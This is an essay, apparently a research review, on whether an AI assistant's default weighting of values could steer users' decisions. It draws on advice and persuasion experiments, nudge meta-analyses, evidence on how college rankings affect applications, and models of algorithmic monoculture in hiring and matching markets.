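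Their written advice did not become more alike either. On a map of text similarity, the choice of dilemma explained 81% of the variation and the participant's group explained 0.6%. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest convergence.

Even if AI advice doesn't make people's weights converge, it can change what a population chooses by shifting everyone's weights in the same direction. Researchers who measured only diversity of opinion would miss this change. In the earlier example of two job offers, 44% of people choose the job with more growth when left to themselves. If everyone's weight on growth rises by 0.1, the share increases to 54%, although people differ about as much as they did before.

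### Accepting a decision but not its reasons

A user can also follow a recommendation without adopting the weights behind it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

In one dilemma, the user could go to their friend Maya's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who cares more about kindness than achievement, the researchers treated the party as the decision that fits their values. The three advisers then differed as follows:

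| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for Maya | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay home | Caring for Maya means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The last column shows how often participants, across all eight dilemmas, picked each adviser as the one they would want to ask. They picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option more often than either of the other two, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to offer an alternative, provided it appeals to something they care about.

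A less interesting explanation is that the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would do. Someone who values kindness might still have stayed home, in which case the adviser in the last row matched their decision as well.

The result shows how advice could change a choice without changing the weights. Suppose a user in the job example puts 0.4 on growth and 0.6 on closeness to family. The totals are 5.4 for A and 6.8 for B, so the user should take B. An assistant then argues that A's higher salary would pay for frequent visits home, and the user raises A's family score from 3 to 6. A's total becomes 7.2 and A wins, but a questionnaire about values would show no change because the user cares about family exactly as much as before.

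Changing beliefs may well be the easier way to influence people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text conversations. The number of checkable factual claims each type of persuader made correlated strongly with how far it moved opinion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

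Park and colleagues also asked participants whether they would use the advisers for new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job candidates. Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. They also stopped favouring the adviser that matched only their reasons. The tasks were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks differed from the others, so the differences between the three figures are approximate.

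Participants with stronger priorities turned down drafts more often. The third with the strongest priorities did so in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. If real users behave the same way, the people who follow an assistant's default will mostly be those it would harm least.

### Whether people act on the advice

The best evidence on personal advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it.

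That figure is high, but 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice from their chat. The 16-point gap is a better guide than the headline figure, but still a rough one, because trying a suggestion about a hobby is easier than changing jobs. Career advice had the lowest uptake of the three subjects, at 64.8%. People also reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, so they were not acting only on trivial suggestions. Giving the model personal information about the user raised reported uptake slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

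Self-reports don't show whether advice changed someone's plans or only confirmed them. A person who already wanted to apply for a promotion, and whose assistant agreed, would count as having followed advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that people act after talking to an assistant, but weak evidence that they act on its priorities instead of their own.

Experiments that record real behaviour avoid this problem, but they mostly test deliberate persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a persuasive AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a measured shift in attitudes is a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children.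 Talking to an AI fundraiser raised donations by about 21 pence relative to a control group, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers.

Shopping is closer to everyday advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), assistants instructed to promote sponsored books led more participants to select them, with consistent effects across five leading models. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead, and only about 35% kept it at baseline. Most evidently did not care much about their choice, which probably made them easier to steer. People usually care more about choosing a college or a job, and an accidental leaning is likely to be weaker than an instruction to sell.

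### What research on defaults adds

In psychology, a default is usually the option a person gets by doing nothing, such as enrolment in a pension scheme unless they opt out. It is the best-known kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or incentives. An AI agent that books a hotel room unless the user objects creates a default. A chatbot's recommendation is weaker, since the user still has to act on it.

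Published research on nudges exaggerates their effects. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) re-examines a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which combined 455 estimates from 334 studies. The re-analysis models two sources of bias. Journals tend to publish striking results, and researchers sometimes try several analyses until one reaches statistical significance. It estimates an average published effect of 0.53 standard deviations, and an average true effect of 0.17 after correcting for both biases.

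If half of people would choose an option anyway, an effect of 0.53 would raise its share to about 70%, and an effect of 0.17 would raise it to about 57%. In the example of the two jobs, 30% of users followed the assistant regardless of their own weights. With the corrected effect of 0.17, that figure would be about 12%. The share choosing job A would then rise from 44% to 51% instead of 61%, which would still change many people's choices in a population of millions.

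This average is only a rough guide because it covers many kinds of nudge, and defaults may be stronger than most. The re-analysis also concerns nudges in ordinary forms and settings, without an adviser that can answer objections. Users do seem to notice poor arguments. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

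### What remains after weeks or months

Entrenchment would require people to keep their new priorities, and the evidence for this is the thinnest. Most of it comes from following up with people after one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants about the same policies again, usually about ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. That is small, but more than the human persuaders could show. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

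Some brief interventions have effects that last longer than the half-hour in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. They cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. They also cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, that openly targeted a particular value and still had a detectable effect on people's values four weeks later. An assistant's default weighting is not designed to shift people's judgements or openly target a value, so its effect on any one occasion probably fades faster.

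Real users return to AI repeatedly, but few trials have followed them for long. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Participants' views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated exposure, whether or not the model had personal information about them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers 1,400 US adults, most of whom had 12 advice sessions over three weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a collaboration with OpenAI, covers a month of daily use. These trials concern how people feel about AI and about each other, not how they weigh, for example, a salary against time with their family.

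Comparing the values of people who ask an assistant about everything with those of people who rarely do will not show whether its advice changed them, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignment made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may already have been different from the others.

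A convincing test would randomly assign people to assistants with different default weightings, let them use these for several months, and measure both their choices and their priorities when no assistant is involved. Until someone runs such a test, it is unknown whether small shifts from repeated conversations add up, cancel out or weaken as users grow familiar with the advice.

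## How college rankings changed where students apply

The formula behind a college ranking is an older kind of default weighting, and researchers have decades of data on how it affects people's choices. U.S. News & World Report first ranked American colleges in 1983, using a poll of college presidents. By 2012, the ranking combined 15 indicators, such as graduation rates, class sizes and test scores (Qian, 2012, *Quality Disclosure, Limited Attention and the Availability Heuristic*). Every reader saw the same order, and colleges report how many applications they receive, so researchers can check whether applicants followed the ranking.

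### Separating a college's rank from its quality

The first study of the subject, Monks and Ehrenberg's *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (1999), examined 30 selective private colleges over 11 years. According to Qian's summary, when a college rose one place, its acceptance rate was 0.40 percentage points lower the next year, and the share of admitted students who enrolled was 0.17 points higher. The study did not rule out another explanation, which is that a college that improves may both climb the ranking and attract more applicants, even if no applicant reads the ranking.

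Colleges that fell in the rankings also spent more to attract students. Blair (2000), in *Study: College Rankings Affect Aid Packages*, reported that a ten-place change was associated with a 4% change in the size of financial aid packages, worth hundreds of dollars to a family. Ehrenberg explained that colleges that fell gave larger grants instead of cutting tuition because a tuition cut might look like weakness. "We do not find huge effects, but we find a consistent story," Monks said. An editor at U.S. News replied that changes of 2 to 4% happen all the time for many reasons. That could explain a change at one college in one year, but not a consistent pattern across 30 colleges. A more serious objection is that some of those colleges may really have improved or declined.

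Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, estimated the effect of rank by using changes that U.S. News made to its own formula. These changes move colleges up or down for reasons unrelated to anything the colleges have done, so a later change in applications probably comes from the rank itself. Luca and Smith found that a rise of one place increased applications by what they call one percentage point. This presumably means 1%, since they were measuring the number of applications and not a rate. For a college that usually gets 20,000 applications, that is 200 more. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*, put Luca and Smith's effect at 1 to 2%, and Qian quotes 2.07% from a 2012 version of Luca and Smith's paper.

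### The same data in alphabetical order

Luca and Smith's second finding, which is more relevant to default weightings, is that a college's underlying rank had no effect on applications when U.S. News listed colleges alphabetically. Before its 1996 edition, the magazine gave individual ranks only to the top 25 national universities and listed the next 25 alphabetically. From 1996 it ranked all 50. Readers of the alphabetical list still had data on each college's quality and an explanation of the method, so a determined applicant could have worked out roughly which colleges would rank near 26th and which near 50th.

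If applicants had used the magazine mainly as a source of facts, the alphabetical list would have served them almost as well as the ranking. That list did not weight the facts and add them into a score. Applicants who had to do this themselves either skipped it or used their own weights. When U.S. News did it for them, some followed the resulting ranking.

A published rank also gives a college public status, which may explain part of the rank's effect beyond the effort it saves applicants. An applicant may care that parents, friends and employers will know the college as 27th in the country, and they wouldn't know a rank the applicant had calculated privately. *Getting on the Front Page* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2009) gives the example of a mother who thinks the local university teaches very well but still wants her daughter to go somewhere with a big name. Luca and Smith's comparison does not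 separate the effect of status from that of saved effort.

### Getting onto the first page

In the printed U.S. News guide, a page break always separated colleges ranked 50th or better from the rest. Meyer and colleagues tested whether applicants reacted to the break, using the 2004 to 2013 editions and about 2,600 yearly observations of colleges. In simplified form, their model was

ln(applications) = smooth function of rank + β × (1 if rank is worse than 50, otherwise 0) + controls + error

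The smooth function captures the gradual decline in applications from the top of the list to the bottom, so β measures only a sudden drop at the page break. The controls include the college's applications in the previous year. Most estimates of β fell between about −0.02 and −0.06, so a college lost roughly 2 to 6% of its applications by falling onto the second page. The magazine's own quality score showed no matching drop at the page break.

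Without controls, the drop at the page break appears to be 17% for national universities and 34% for liberal arts colleges, but much of that reflects lasting differences between colleges. The drop was weaker in later years, when survey and search data suggest that the printed guide mattered less, as one would expect if applicants were reacting to the page itself.

Bowman and Bastedo found a similar effect in slightly earlier data. Liberal arts colleges that moved onto the front page received 9.6% more applications the following year. Only 15 liberal arts colleges moved on or off the page in the period, so the exact figure is uncertain.

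Reback and Alter (2014), in *True for Your School?*, found that a place in the U.S. News top 25 was associated with 6 to 10% more applications, and that a college's exact rank did not predict how many it received. Some of these gains were applications that other colleges lost. When a close competitor rose to between 11th and 25th, a college's applications fell by 6.3%.

Researchers disagree about whether each place in the rankings matters. Luca and Smith found an effect of about 1% per place. Bowman and Bastedo found 1.5% among the top 25 national universities, but no significant effect on applications among colleges ranked 26th to 50th. The studies cover different years and colleges, which may explain some of the disagreement. The evidence is stronger that applications rise when a college becomes more visible, whether through an explicit rank, a place on the first page or membership of a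 well-known group.

Applicants also responded to lists that reflected different values. The Princeton Review, a rival guide, publishes lists of 20 colleges in various categories. Reback and Alter found that applications rose by 2.9% for colleges on its list of happy students and by 2.3% for those on its list of beautiful campuses, and fell by 5.2% for those on its list of "Unsightly, Tiny" campuses. Applicants acted on these priorities even though U.S. News, by far the best-known ranking, gave them no direct weight in its formula.

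### New weights for the same colleges

In September 2023 U.S. News made what it called "the most significant methodological change in the rankings' history", according to Georgetown University. It dropped class size, which had counted for 8% of the score, and cut the weight on spending per student from 10% to 8%. BestColleges' *U.S. News 2024 Rankings Reveal Few Surprises* lists several additions, including a weight of 2.5% for the graduation rate of students who are the first in their family to attend college, and 5% for the share of graduates who earn more than a typical high school graduate.

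Public universities gained from the change. *A tool across eras* (Gu, 2024) reported that UCLA and Berkeley both rose from 20th to 15th. Campus Times, the University of Rochester's student newspaper, calculated that among the previous year's top 75, public universities rose by 5.6 places on average and private ones fell by 7. Rochester fell from 36th to 47th. Brandeis fell 16 places, Wake Forest 18 and Tulane 29.

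A university's quality doesn't change enough in one year to explain a 29-place fall. The magazine updated its data as well as its weights, but a change in weights alone can move a college several places. Suppose a ranker moves 8% of the weight from class size to the graduation rate of poorer students. A private college that scores 95 for class size and 60 for that graduation rate loses 0.08 × 35, or 2.8 points. A public university with the opposite scores gains 2.8 points. If neighbouring colleges are half a point apart, the private college falls five or six places when the other colleges' scores stay the same, and further if public universities below it gain points.

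The new ranking may well be better for many applicants. A student from a poor family has good reason to care whether similar students graduate, and the old formula gave that little weight. But the new list was less useful to applicants who cared most about small classes.

No study seems to have measured how the 2023 change affected applications. The change would be a good test of the competing findings, which predict different results. Rochester fell 11 places but stayed outside the top 25 and inside the top 50. If each place changes applications by 1%, Rochester should have lost about a tenth of them, but it should have lost almost none if only the well-known boundaries matter. Its head of enrolment said he was not worried about recruiting top students, though he would have had reason to say so either way. One university would prove little, but comparing dozens that the formula moved by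 different amounts could settle the question.

### Evidence that applicants pay little attention

The consulting firm Art & Science Group surveyed just over 800 recent high school graduates who were about to start at four-year colleges, and the results suggest that few students follow rankings closely. According to Inside Higher Ed's *'U.S. News' Rankings Not the 'Behemoth' Perceived*, 58% had considered rankings in some way, but only 5% thought they knew the U.S. News rank of their first-choice college, and about 3% got it right. A principal at the firm said students use rankings to find "the right neighborhood" rather than the exact address. Students rated academic quality, cost and safety as more important than rankings.

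These answers fit the finding that boundaries matter more than exact places. They are also compatible with an effect of 1% per place, which requires only a small minority of applicants to react. A rank can also influence a student who doesn't remember it. In 1999 one high school senior told Blair that she had crossed the University of the Pacific off her list because U.S. News put it in the third tier. A student like her could still fail the survey's question, which was about the college she ended up wanting most.

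Frye and Ryan's study of law schools is a more direct challenge. They asked whether a school that rises in U.S. News becomes more attractive to students the following year. To measure attractiveness, they took the scores on the LSAT (the law school admission test) and the undergraduate grades of each school's entering class, at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then calculated

index = average of the six figures, each in standard deviations from the mean school

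and ranked the schools on this index. Their reasoning is that schools compete for students with high scores and grades, so the schools that enrol them must be the ones students prefer. Finally, they correlated each school's change in U.S. News rank with its change on their own ranking a year later.

The eight yearly correlations, for U.S. News changes from 2014–15 to 2021–22, were −0.12, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04, −0.06, −0.05, 0.09 and −0.15, an average of −0.02. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two changes rose and fell in exact proportion. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation. With eight years of data and most of the country's law schools, a substantial positive link should have shown up on this measure if one existed. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants have become largely indifferent to changes in rank, probably because they can now get so much information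 elsewhere.

They also see the negative correlations growing stronger in recent years, but the figures don't support this, since the second-to-last correlation is the highest of the eight. With slightly fewer than 200 schools, chance alone would produce correlations of up to about 0.14 in either direction, and only the last one falls outside that range.

### What Frye and Ryan's measure could miss

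The grades and test scores of entering students depend on the school's decisions as well as the students'. If a law school falls ten places and some of its best applicants lose interest, it can offer larger scholarships or admit a smaller class, and its median test score may not move. Frye and Ryan's index would then show no change in preference, although the school had to pay to keep its median steady. Monks and Ehrenberg found that colleges gave larger aid packages after a fall in rank, which suggests that this is a real possibility. Frye and Ryan also note that deans may reshape an entering class in response to a fall.

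The index also leaves out applications. By Qian's account, Luca and Smith found that a higher rank brought colleges more applications but had no statistically significant effect on entrants' average test scores, or on the share of admitted students who enrolled. If researchers had judged those colleges by their entrants alone, they might have concluded that the ranking had no influence. (Bowman and Bastedo did find small gains in test scores, so the evidence from colleges is mixed.)

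Luck could also lower the correlation. A school that enrols an unusually strong class may rise in U.S. News, because scores and grades are part of the formula. The next class will probably be closer to normal, so the school would fall on Frye and Ryan's index just after rising in U.S. News. Whether this happens depends on which class's figures go into each edition.

Frye and Ryan also studied changes in rank, but applicants might ignore small yearly changes and rely on a school's usual position. Their earlier ranking of schools by entrants' credentials broadly resembled the U.S. News order. Students may follow U.S. News, or both rankings may reflect reputations that already existed. Bowman and Bastedo's method also can't measure the effect of a college's usual position, because it compares each college only with itself in other years.

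Researchers can measure preferences more directly. Knowledge at Wharton's *An unbiased way to rank schools* describes a survey that recorded where students applied, which colleges admitted them, what aid they were offered and where they went. Each decision is a choice between colleges the student could attend. The top of the resulting list looked familiar, but Duke, which was fifth in U.S. News, came 19th. *Prestige in Numbers* (2025) infers a ranking of American MBA programmes from applicants' test scores and where they sent them, so it captures what people wanted before any school accepted or rejected them. Similar year-by-year records for law schools would test Frye and Ryan's conclusion far better than entrants' grades can. Frye and Ryan say that probably only the Law School Admission Council has such data, and that it won't release them.

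By contrast, Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, used data bought from the magazine and found significant effects on applicants' choices, particularly at lower-ranked schools, but no sign that employers responded. Both pairs of researchers could be right, because Stake and Alexeev's data are older and the ranking's influence may have faded since. Frye and Ryan showed that recent changes in rank did not visibly change who enrolled, but this doesn't show that applicants don't care about rank. Their data also end too early to judge the current law school formula. They doubt that many applicants will choose Penn or Virginia over Harvard just because U.S. News now ranks Harvard sixth. That seems right, because a new weighting probably has the least influence where people already hold a firm opinion.

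### What carries over to assistants

An assistant can present its answer in either of the ways that Luca and Smith compared. A user who asks for the facts about five colleges has to weigh them, much like a reader of the alphabetical list, whereas the assistant does the weighing for a user who asks which of the five is best. If people treat assistants as they treated the magazine, default weights will matter far more when users ask for the best college, even if the assistant has the same information in both cases.

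The first-page effect probably carries over to AI assistants too, and could be stronger. Applicants reading the guide could turn the page to find the college ranked 51st, but a user given an assistant's short list would have to ask for more, and may not think to ask about universities they have never heard of. The 2 to 6% figure does not apply to assistants, though, because it measures the effect of a page break on readers who had the whole guide.

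An AI assistant's recommendation may carry much less public status than a college ranking. Applicants may value a rank partly because their parents and future employers know it, whereas only the student sees a recommendation in a private chat. An assistant could still reflect the status that colleges already have, for example by favouring famous names.

Applying to another college is also a small commitment, requiring only a fee and perhaps another essay. The evidence that rankings change where students enrol is weaker than the evidence that they change where students apply. Money seems to limit the effect. Griffith and Rask (2007), as quoted in *Rethinking national university rankings*, found that students who paid full price were more likely to choose a college ranked even a few places higher, while students who received aid responded less. Their data came only from Colgate University.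 If assistants work the same way, their default weights will have more effect on which options people consider than on which they choose, and the least effect on people with tight budgets.

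## How a shared ranking links separate choices

When a college's rank rises and more people apply, everyone who applies there faces more competition, including those who never saw the ranking. A shared ranking therefore links decisions that people make separately. Researchers have developed the theory mostly for the reverse situation, in which many employers or colleges use one algorithm to choose among people. Only part of it applies when many people use one assistant to choose among jobs or colleges.

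### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

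An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One of three candidates is outstanding and worth 10 points to the firm that hires her. The other two are worth 2 points each. The algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A human evaluator ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. If only one firm were hiring, it would do better on average with the algorithm.

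If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that hires first hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires her if its evaluator ranked her first (50%), or ranked her second behind the person the first firm hired (half of 30%, or 15%). Together the firms hire her in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%, of cases. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list, which include her 80% of the time.

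The average value of a firm's hire, in points, is then:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 5.30 | 5.04 |
| The algorithm | 5.80 | 5.20 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm regardless of what the other firm does. But when both switch, each averages 5.20 points, less than the 5.30 they averaged before. The loss arises because a separate evaluator finds someone the first firm wrongly passed over 65% of the time, while the algorithm, when it fails to rank her first, ranks her second only half the time.

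Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must still be better, on average, than the second person on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others do not. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

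The calculated losses are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. The losses disappear if the algorithm is good enough. If the algorithm in the example put the outstanding candidate in its top two 85% of the time, both firms would do better with it than with their own evaluators.

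### Why independent errors can cancel

The benefit of separate evaluations grows with the number of firms, as Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, showed. In their model, all firms agree on what makes a good applicant, but each sees only an estimate:

estimate = true value + random error

In this model, firms that share an algorithm all see the same estimate of an applicant, while firms that evaluate separately each get an estimate with its own error. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants have their own preferences among firms. The outcome is a stable matching, meaning no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Every firm ends up with the same pass mark, and applicants who beat it at one or more firms take the offer they like best.

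With separate evaluations, an applicant's highest estimate determines whether they get a job. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1 and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A single error has a standard deviation of 0.29, which is large enough to put many applicants in the wrong order. But if 25 firms evaluate each applicant separately, the applicant's highest error averages 0.46, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Nearly everyone's highest estimate is then their true value plus roughly the same amount, so ranking applicants by that estimate puts most of them in the right order. As the number of firms grows, the people who get jobs are almost exactly the best applicants, although no single firm judges accurately. With a shared algorithm, each applicant gets the same error at every firm, so adding firms doesn't improve the order.

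This result holds only if errors are independent and rarely extreme. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that they are independent. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive people, and developers train different algorithms on overlapping data. Hedden and Raghavan also cite later work by Peng and Garg on errors that are often extreme. In that case, the highest estimate any firm makes of an applicant mostly reflects luck, and with enough firms, separate evaluations do no better than choosing at random.

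Applicants who get jobs tend to do better under a shared algorithm. Someone who beats the pass mark at one firm beats it at all of them, and so gets their first choice. With separate evaluations, their only offer may come from a firm far down their list. A shared algorithm improves a strong applicant's chance of a first-choice job, but a single bad estimate can leave them without any job. Sending more applications helps only under separate evaluations, which therefore favour people who can afford the fees. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds that outcomes become more efficient as rankings agree more, but that inequality can grow if they agree more about one group than about another.

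### How large the loss can be

Firms in Peng and Garg's model cannot abandon the shared algorithm when it serves them badly. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) let any number of firms choose among any number of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) They proved that in any equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its ranking alone, the hires have at least half the expected total value that the best coordinated choice of rankings would achieve.

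The proof starts with the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, other firms may hire some of them before their own firm's turn. If the people hired early account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the equilibrium has at least that much value too, because they all have jobs in it. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who are still available when their own firm chooses. Suppose one firm switches to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement while the others keep theirs. The values that each firm could expect from such a switch add up to at least as much as those available people contribute. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much in total.

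Half is the worst case. In the example with the outstanding candidate, the equilibrium gives 10.40 points, which is 96% of the 10.84 points the firms would get from the best arrangement, where one uses the algorithm and the other uses its evaluator. The guarantee assumes that a candidate is worth the same to every firm, and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A ranking strongly biased against some candidates breaks the second assumption, and with enough bias the loss has no limit.

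In these models, firms hire in turn or reach a stable matching, so every job gets filled. Real employers often choose whom to interview at the same time, without knowing whom the others have chosen. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when these employers all see the same scores. Suppose two firms can interview one person each, and the scores give one applicant an 80% chance of passing and another 60%. If both firms interview the stronger applicant, they can make at most one hire between them. If one firm interviews the weaker applicant instead, the expected number of hires is 1.4, and that firm's own chance of hiring rises from less than 50% to 60%.

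Baek and colleagues found that when interview places are scarce, firms that avoid each other in this way come close to the best possible result without anyone coordinating them. But a firm needs to know how many others want the same applicant, and it might need hundreds of past cases to learn this from its own records. In practice, the hiring platform would have to provide this information.

### Whether more people go without

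Critics of monoculture often worry less about average quality than about the people a shared algorithm rejects. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, warn of systemic exclusion, in which widely shared algorithms or data arbitrarily shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. In the extreme case, called systemic rejection, a person is turned down everywhere they apply. Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not wrong the people it rejects. An algorithm can learn equally silly rules from accidents in its training data. For example, if the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be bad employees, it may mark down every Williams graduate. If many employers use that algorithm, or others trained on the same data, those graduates may have no other employer to turn to.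 This can happen even if the algorithm passes the standard tests of fairness between groups. People make mistakes too, but Creel (2025), in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, notes that different people usually make different ones.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job under either system. Their simplest case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 going first. Nothing is known about the rankings, so every order is equally likely.

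C has a one in three chance of missing out whether the firms share a ranking or rank separately. With a shared ranking, C misses out only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. With separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs of orders. Firm 1 ranks A first in two of its six orders, and Firm 2 prefers B to C in three of its six, so C gets no job in six of the pairs where Firm 1 chooses A. C also gets no job in six of the pairs where Firm 1 chooses B. C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, and both firms rank C last in only four of those 12.

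The same reasoning applies to groups as long as nothing is known about the algorithms' biases. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm would be more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole group. If none did, separate algorithms could still exclude a group by chance, but a shared one could not. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on a single ranking than when they depend on many rankings and the order in which firms hire.

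Some critics object that a shared algorithm gives each candidate either no chance of being hired or a certainty of it, while separate algorithms give almost everyone some chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that separate algorithms are just as predictable once the hiring order is settled. Giving everyone some chance is also not always fairer. If one candidate deserves a 90% chance and another 10%, giving the first the job outright comes closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin.

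### Creel's case beyond the number of jobs

Counting jobs does not fully answer Creel. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel focuses on software that decides which applications a human will read. A person who takes one job leaves the others open, but many employers can read the same person's application. Suppose ten employers receive the same 100 applications and each reads 10. If they share a ranking, they all read the same 10, and nobody reads the other 90. If their selections are unrelated, about 35 go unread. A shared ranking can therefore greatly increase the number of people whom no employer considers, even if the number without jobs stays the same.

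Creel bases the moral claim on contractualism, the view that a system is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom the software always filters out could reasonably reject it if a cheap and practical alternative would reduce this exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. Creel's preferred alternative adds some randomness to the filtering.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, particularly if they never find out they were considered. They compare the applicant to a sports team that missed the playoffs but had a chance when the season began. This argument is persuasive for one round of hiring, but less so when the same accidental rule filters someone out for years, because they lose their chance each time for a reason unrelated to their work.

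They doubt that this will happen often, since a good algorithm should respond to new experience and qualifications. Separate firms can also reject the same person repeatedly. If Firm 1 prefers A, then B, then C, and Firm 2 ranks them in the opposite order, they hire A and C but not B. B is rejected again the next year even if both firms reverse their rankings. Finding out which pattern is more common requires real hiring data, not theory. But the number of people without jobs is a weak argument against monoculture. A much better one is that the same people are rejected for a lasting, arbitrary reason.

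### When people compete for the same places

When people use assistants to choose among options, a college that no assistant mentions is in the same position as a job applicant whom every employer rejects. The users may also lose out if the options are rival, meaning that once one person takes a place, no one else can have it.

Suppose two courses are equally good and have 50 places each, and 100 students apply to one course each. Sixty of them follow the same assistant, which breaks the tie in favour of the first course for a trivial reason, such as alphabetical order. The other 40 split evenly. The first course receives 80 applications and turns away 30, while the second receives 20 and has 30 empty places. If all 100 students had tossed a coin, about four on average would have been turned away.

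This is congestion, and it happens even though nobody received bad advice. The courses were equally good, so no student could have spotted an error in the recommendation. The loss would disappear if the 30 rejected students could then apply to the second course, and real applicants often apply to several courses at once. Congestion then wastes time and effort but leaves few places empty. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about fixed numbers of jobs likewise holds only if the market eventually fills those jobs.

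Even when everyone gets a place, a ranking may not make people better off on average. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, split the value of an option into two parts:

value = (1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

Quality is the same for everyone, while fit depends on the person. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when fit matters more. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and two students must take different courses, one with quality 8 and the other with quality 4. Quality contributes 0.5 × (8 + 4), or 6 points in total, no matter who takes which course. If a public ranking of quality helps the student who chooses first get the better course, the other student loses as much as the first gains. But if each student has a fit of 6 with a different course and 0 with the other, information about fit can add another 6 points in total by helping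 both students choose the course that suits them.

Besbes and colleagues proved more generally that, in markets with as many places as people, a ranking of quality does not raise average welfare, however accurate it is, but even imperfect information about fit does. An assistant that applies one default weighting to everyone resembles the public ranking. If it uses the student's stated priorities instead, it resembles the personalised recommendation and also spreads demand.

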